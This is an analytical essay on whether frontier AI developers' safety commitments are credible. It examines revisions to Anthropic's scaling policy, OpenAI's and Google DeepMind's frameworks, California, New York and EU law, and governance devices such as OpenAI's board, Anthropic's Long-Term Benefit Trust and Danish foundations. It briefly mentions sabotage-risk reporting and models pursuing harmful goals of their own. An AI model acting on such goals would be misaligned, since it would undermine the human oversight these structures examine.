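On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It had required protection against theft by employees, except by highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft.

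This explanation may be correct. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. If the policy had required six months' notice of any weakening, the company would have had to guard against these insiders in the meantime or hold the model back. Anthropic's summary of this version still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

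### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic called its scaling policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. For each kind of dangerous ability, the new text has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry are similar for AI that could help people with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, and expects these to meet its recommendation. The two differ much more for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund unconventional security research, keep central records of all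 critical work on its models, test the models' behaviour systematically and test its safeguards by attacking them. It says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals' were weak. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company that always used its escape clause would end up with the same safeguards under either policy. But under the old policy it would have had to announce that it was lowering them, whereas now it can leave them as they are.

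The rewrite also removed the automation threshold, which covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had recently found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. If one did, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models whether or not they crossed the lower threshold, and it had published one such report two weeks before the rewrite.

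Anthropic replaced the pause with the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal, chose how to measure success and judged the result. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October 2026, nearly three months early.

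Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the models on sale and any internal models that might pose significantly greater risks, and the company has to explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If the company justifies going ahead largely because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust have to approve the report. The old escape clause let the company rely on its rivals' weakness without that approval, at least in the parts quoted by Williams and Freund and by Stelling and colleagues.

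Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports are valuable, particularly because they cover internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. They point out that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place. They also welcome its promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can at similar cost, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

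They think Anthropic was right to drop the pause commitment openly and add other measures, rather than take either of two alternatives. It could have kept the commitment and honoured it, but it believed this would leave it behind. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but this would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Their preference depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Someone who thought there was a fair chance of a pause would see dropping the commitment as a greater loss.

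Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and might have persuaded governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits the danger but justifies the release anyway would have much less effect. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They describe the company as "grading its own homework", and think it could easily have promised more. For example, it could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals, or to get the board's approval before releasing its most capable models.

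Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. In April, it added a statement that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In July, it promised to say so whenever it removed material from a public Risk Report, but it also dropped the requirement to show the complete version to all regular-clearance staff. Now it only has to show that version to at least 200 people, and the rest get one with minor cuts.

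### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

The revisions in April and July also changed how Anthropic defines the automation of AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating progress. The second condition means roughly that the pace of progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to double, and that automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. If computing power and efficiency normally each tripled in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the pace would bring two years' progress in one, an eighty-one-fold gain.

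In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Its reason was that progress might then be expected to continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. This reason is coherent, but it means that AI could be doing most of the research without meeting the threshold if something else was holding progress back.

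Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments, then report to the board and the trust. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

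METR, an outside evaluation organisation, had reached a similar view slightly earlier, after studying confidential evidence at Anthropic's invitation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't check this judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, and that much of this evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it.

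If a model had met this threshold under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to protect it against state-backed hackers, pause, or use the escape clause. Under the new policy, the announcement mainly commits the company to the research, record-keeping and testing in its own column, and to an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Anthropic would have to delay the model only if one of its conditional promises about competitors applied.

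The announcement offers some support for Karnofsky's prediction that staff would be more honest about a model's abilities when less depended on the answer. It is also what one would expect from a company that had made triggering its policy much less burdensome. At the end of November, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy does not generally require such a pause, so Anthropic can decide when to resume.

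### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The revised version sets two thresholds for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

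The 2025 revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting them, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. This provision is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because the other developer must already have released its system. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

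At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through much the same process. OpenAI's directors therefore have an explicit power to overrule executives on a particular model, whereas Anthropic's directors mostly learn of such decisions after executives have made them.

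In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. By November, the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. It had also begun to require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These procedures are stricter, but OpenAI can change them too.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function", while the previous version named three internal councils, as Stelling and colleagues note. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 also allows the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

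Stelling and colleagues point out that such provisions make developers' standards depend on one another. Suppose Acme relaxes its safeguards because Bolt's are weak, but keeps them slightly stricter than Bolt's. Bolt assesses its own models by how much risk they add to what is already on the market. Acme's change makes that amount smaller, so Bolt can relax its safeguards in turn. Each step may follow the text of both policies, although neither company would have accepted the final result at the start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignored them.

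### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from the practices of dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, which are how a company finds risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more checked the scores for consistency.

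Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the frameworks could improve a good deal by borrowing from the others.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the study assessed what the frameworks promise, not whether the companies deliver it or whether their procedures work well. Other organisations using different criteria have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas here Meta is slightly ahead. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Frameworks also get little or no credit for being hard to change. Anthropic's policy came first, but the company replaced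 that version in February 2026.

The individual findings are more useful than the ranking. No developer scored as high as 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could check. Most frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. On pausing, many say that the company "may consider" it or will act "as appropriate". Such language protects a company from having to do something foolish, but it also makes a broken promise very hard to identify.

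Two companies weakened their frameworks during the study. One was xAI, which committed in its February 2025 draft to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications. It also removed specific thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, a model xAI released in July, had exceeded one of them in tests of hacking ability.

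Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds as AI that substantially accelerated research, for example by doubling the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 replaced the 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates". DeepMind had also promised to update its safety arguments as it learned more, but in version 3.0 it said only that it might do so if necessary.

Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the changes may reflect learning, and that a company's internal practice can improve while its public text gets vaguer. They contrast both cases with Anthropic's rewrite, which came with a long explanation. An explanation helps outsiders judge whether a change was reasonable, so it is useful even when the company was free to drop the commitment. But having to explain a change doesn't stop a company that is willing to explain it.

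### What the law adds

Three laws now stand behind these policies. All of them require more than publication, though in different ways.

| | Must the developer follow its framework? | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The state's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
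| EU AI Act | Yes, if it has signed the code of practice; all developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their staff use. They also mustn't make false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance. This last duty covers some of the insincerity that critics allege, because a company that didn't intend to follow its framework would have to be careful about what it said.

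The fines are small for a company with $500 million a year in revenue, which earns $1 million in under eighteen hours. Suppose Acme would gain $50 million by launching a model after two weeks of tests instead of six. Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. If a court counted the whole lapse as one violation, Acme would pay at most $1 million. Even if every missing day counted separately, it would pay at most $28 million, which is less than it would gain by launching early. The publicity from a court case might cost Acme more than the fine, depending on its customers.

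The RAISE Act now resembles SB 53, but it began as a stronger bill. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of their own policies. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed the ban and reduced the fines. The amended law mostly requires developers to keep the commitments they write for themselves.

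Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. If Acme writes that it will test every model for 42 days, it breaks the law by testing one for 41, but if it writes that it will test each model "as appropriate", it will probably never break the law. The law also leaves escape clauses in place, because a developer that uses one properly is complying with its framework.

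European law depends less on what the developer chooses to write. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by signing the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have. Signatories must create a framework that meets the code's criteria, follow it, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is below that level.

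The code is voluntary, so breaking it isn't automatically an offence. But a signatory that ignored its own framework would find it harder to argue that it had met its duties under the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. If Acme's worldwide turnover were $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. A one-in-five chance of paying it would be an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the $50 million from an early launch. A restriction on sales could hurt Acme sooner and more than a fine would.

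The legal duties may not cover a developer's best-known policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations, and its scaling policy refers readers to "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53. Stelling and colleagues scored the scaling policy because they found it more comprehensive. If the attorney general can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic could abandon a promise that appears only in the scaling policy without breaking the duty to comply. A false statement about that promise might still be an offence.

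There are sensible reasons for having two documents. A company can promise more in a voluntary policy if it won't be fined for every shortfall, and the Roadmap's goals would probably be less ambitious if missing one were illegal. But readers need to know which document each promise is in. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary one, the main penalty for breaking it is still damage to Anthropic's reputation.

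Amodei has proposed an outline for laws that would go further, with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and Amodei hopes to "formalize" its other voluntary steps over time. A legal limit on the speed of self-improvement would bind a developer in a way that SB 53 can't, because the developer couldn't remove it by changing its own policy.

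### The policies against the five tests

The ratings below show how well the three leading developers' policies meet the five tests of a credible commitment, first on their own and then when backed by each kind of law.

| Test | Policy alone | With California's or New York's law | With EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable trigger | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Timely cost of backing out | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
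| Outside enforcer | Absent | Strong | Strong |
| Limits on amendment | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Flexibility | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

The triggers rate as weak because the companies define them, run most of the tests and interpret the results. The trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy was better because an outsider with access could have checked whether a model succeeded on half of the listed tasks. METR's work in 2026 shows that an independent body can examine even a vague threshold if the company cooperates. The Commission doesn't need cooperation, but it will face the same ambiguous evidence.

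The state laws' greatest contribution is an enforcer that no developer controls, but an attorney general can do little to threaten a developer if the fine is small and the framework is vague. The Commission's fines are large enough to matter, but its investigations are slow, and an executive who gives less weight to the future may discount a penalty that is two years away. The Commission's power to restrict sales is therefore more useful, provided it is willing to use that power against a popular product.

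The policies do best on flexibility, but mostly because so little in them is fixed. Amador and colleagues' work on saving suggests that a fixed minimum with discretion above it would be better. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do looks like such a minimum, but the board can lower it. European law comes closer to setting a real minimum, because a developer that rewrites its framework must still reduce the risks to an acceptable level and satisfy the AI Office that it has done so.

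In California, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule applies to good and bad changes alike, and the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. Acme could cut its testing period from six weeks to two, launch a model the next day, and publish its reasons weeks later.

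## Boards, trusts and charters as commitment devices

Some developers have given power over the company to people who don't profit from its sales, because a director can vote against a reckless launch on the day of the launch, while a regulator may take years to punish it.

Suppose delaying a model would cut Acme AI's share price by a tenth. A director with $20 million of shares would lose $2 million from the delay, while a director with no shares would lose nothing. Acme could give the director without shares a veto over launches, or let an outside body whose members own no shares choose most of the board. A veto takes effect at once but covers only launches. The power to appoint directors affects everything the board does, but it works more slowly, because the outside body has to find directors who will keep the company's safety commitments under pressure and replace those who don't.

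Guardians who gain nothing from breaking a commitment may still fail to enforce it. They also need to care about it, to learn in time that someone is about to break it, and to have a way to respond if the company defies them.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, left the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and capped investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The cap limited what investors could gain if OpenAI put profit before its mission, though a hundredfold return still left them much to gain. OpenAI could also change the cap, and in 2023 it reportedly agreed to raise it by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years.

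OpenAI's board formally had almost complete control of the company. Most of its six members held no stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

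OpenAI's board controlled a legal entity but not the people and equipment that made it valuable. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology, and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. So employees stood to lose a lot of money within weeks if Altman's removal stood, and the board had told them very little about its reasons.

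One director reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the research had then stopped. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work in a company the nonprofit did not control. Once Microsoft made its offer, the board could no longer get what it wanted by standing firm.

The board didn't lose everything, since Altman accepted an investigation and at first stayed off the new board. Gioino mentions reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can make any very unpopular decision stick than about whether it can enforce a safety commitment.

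The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have been too late to veto it.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its commercial arm. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its offices, could obstruct this because they are responsible for making sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it carried out a revised plan in October. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake in it.

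The attorneys general agreed not to oppose this plan if OpenAI met certain conditions, many of which California set out in a memorandum. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. When the commercial company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

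This gives the committee a clearer veto over releases than any outside body has at Anthropic. The veto also doesn't depend on OpenAI's scaling policy, which the company can rewrite. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers, because nearly the same people run both organisations. For most of the first year, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the commercial board. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who wasn't on the commercial board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review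 of the agreement's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". To replace the commercial directors, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four of the other nine Foundation directors, all of whom sit on the commercial board.

Christiano and Kolter can at least learn more than the 2023 board did. Christiano attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, and the conditions give Kolter similar access. If either of them resigned publicly, outsiders would also almost certainly notice the warning.

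The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly forty times the $41 million it provided in grants that year. Its directors can't keep that money, but they may believe that a richer foundation does more good. Aprill says of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

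Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special share, Class N, lets the OpenAI Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole stake. Bracy thinks this raises questions for the federal securities regulator. Selling would also make the Foundation a more disinterested overseer, since it would keep its power over OpenAI but no longer have a reason to want a higher share price.

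The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions, so they provide the outside enforcement that a scaling policy lacks. But they can also agree to relax the conditions. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against a private plaintiff, Elon Musk, an early donor who had accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission.

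### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh profit, the purpose in the charter, and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. This duty mainly protects directors who want to give up profit, because shareholders can't easily sue them for putting the public first. If Acme became a public benefit corporation, its directors could delay a model with less fear of a lawsuit, but they could also release it and say they had balanced the interests differently.

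Hardly anyone can challenge such a decision. Employees, users and people whom a model might harm have no right to enforce the balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders have that right, and they must hold at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. In a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and most investment funds could meet it. But a fund that would profit from an early launch has little reason to sue to prevent one.

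A shareholder who did sue would probably lose. Delaware law accepts the directors' decision if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if at least some people of sound judgement would approve the decision. Lawsuits to enforce the balance have been extremely rare since Delaware introduced public benefit corporations in 2013. The only disclosure the law requires is a statement to shareholders every two years, which the company doesn't have to publish. A company can give up its public benefit status if its directors propose this and a majority of the votes support it, unless its charter sets stricter requirements.

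Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, the ordinary for-profit company that owns Google DeepMind. She concludes that all three resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest" despite their different legal structures. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form, and competition among them might explain the similarity. But her conclusion is what one would expect if public benefit status allowed restraint without requiring it.

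### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help choose its directors. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which earns it no profit but lets it elect and remove some of them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number it can elect grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. It is now four out of seven. The trust's five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

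The trust hasn't always used this power in full. Longterm Wiki dates the final stage to November 2024, but the trust didn't fill its fourth seat until April 2026, and one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break ties under the charter then in force. So even if the trust's directors had all voted to delay a model, Amodei and the other two could have overruled them.

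The trust has also had vacancies. Two of the first trustees left within a year. Christiano took a job at the American government's AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts of interest with his work as head of RAND. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. By late October there were four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

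When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Even those directors may not get to vote on a release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for executives to refer such decisions to the board.

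Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. AI Safety Verified's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) describes the trust's power, since April 2026, to call for outside reviews of Risk Reports. This is useful because the trustees are busy with other jobs and would otherwise depend on Anthropic's staff for most of what they know about its models. But a review can't stop a launch. The trust comes closest to having a veto when a Risk Report cites rivals as the main reason for going ahead, because such a report needs the trust's approval. The review and approval powers both come from the scaling policy, which the board can amend.

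A trust that elects most of the board can discourage such an amendment, as long as the directors it elects act together and none of their seats is vacant. These directors also make up the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 terms allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier charter set the final level at 85% of the voting power, with an alternative route through a vote of the founders' stock. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, defends the shareholders' power on the grounds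 that the trust is an experiment and its mistakes should be correctable.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from AI Lab Watch, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the trust's details and for never showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The details were still missing in October 2026, when loops read the company's amended charter. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust could choose. Without reading these documents, people can't tell how well the trust works as a commitment device.

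Fried likes the shareholders' power to end the trust, which he and Idan Reiter call a "kill switch". He thinks trustees who could lose their positions will push the company in their preferred direction but not too far. He may be right about how the trustees would behave, but the shareholders' power weakens the commitment. If the trustees back down whenever investors strongly object, the trust will be least effective when a delay is most expensive.

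The stock-market listing in November 2026 moved much of this power from investors to insiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of shares. The founders' company holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and on the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect. The public can buy Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote however many Anthropic issues. Employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a few special matters, and business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes.

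Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that its governance might lead to decisions that hurt profits and the share price, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). It also told them they would generally be unable to affect the result of any shareholder vote. So outside investors can't easily dismiss Anthropic's directors for delaying a model, which makes it harder for the directors to blame investors if they choose not to delay it. Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and keep its staff.

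Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees agree. If he is right, the people who can overrule the trust have a large financial stake in the company. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion. Another billion may matter less to the founders than their reputations or their confidence in their own judgement. Most employees have less money and may feel the loss from a delay more.

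The founders' power can lapse. If most of them can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need more than one election to take over the seats that shareholders fill. The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has also planned for its loss. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone outside the mission obtained that share. Protecting the mission would then depend on the legal duty that hardly anyone can enforce.

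Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he sees it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view, since none of the four is best known for work on AI safety. Such a trust may be quite good at noticing that executives are hiding something, but less good at judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Its new power to approve outside reviewers partly makes up for this weakness, if the trustees know whom to choose.

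### Ben & Jerry's and the Danish foundations

Fried and Reiter found only three companies in which guardians of a mission could override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and was responsible for protecting the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

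The arrangement caused no great public conflict for two decades. In 2021 the independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Gioino reports that seven American states together sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, and that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Some of that fall probably had other causes, since Unilever's costs were rising and it made an unpopular takeover bid during the same period.

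In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's board by giving the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter argue that, as a result, the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. After further political disputes, Unilever dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned. Unilever then spun off its whole ice-cream business.

Ben & Jerry's board had a contract to protect its role, but Unilever controlled the assets and could make a deal with the licensee faster than a court could stop it. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they had authority over the company but Microsoft could offer to hire its employees. Fried says both boards set back their missions by trying to advance them. That is a fair description of the outcomes, but it doesn't show that either board would have done better by giving way, since a board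 that never uses its power for fear of retaliation doesn't protect its mission either.

Danish companies have a longer record of foundation ownership. Some of the largest, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, belong wholly or partly to foundations that their founders or later owners endowed. A foundation has no owners, and nobody can take its assets back. The Danish authorities supervise it and must consent to changes in its charter. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and tend to survive longer than other companies. Founders may have been more likely to give foundations companies that were already sound, which would explain part of the difference.

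These foundations can use their power quickly. Novo Nordisk's foundation owns just over a quarter of the company's shares but has about three quarters of the votes. In October 2025, when the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors to replace, the chair and the other independent directors announced they would leave. Within a month, shareholders elected a new board led by the foundation's chair. Nobody at the company could force the foundation to reverse its decision in the way that OpenAI's staff had forced their board to.

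However, the foundation acted because it thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. It wanted the company to compete better, which staff and investors also wanted. A Danish foundation's purposes usually include the long-term success of the company it owns, so it seldom has to choose between its mission and the company's profits. These foundations show that a nonprofit owner can keep control for a century or more, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss to protect the public.

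These foundations have also changed their rules to meet commercial needs. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own more than half of the company's capital. In 2007 it changed its charter so that it had to own only a quarter of the capital and hold a majority of the votes. This let the brewer raise money for a large takeover while the foundation kept control.

### Enforcement, amendment, information and speed

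The structures differ in who enforces the mission, who can change the rules, what the enforcers know and whether they can act in time.

| Structure | Enforcer | Who can change or end it | Information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
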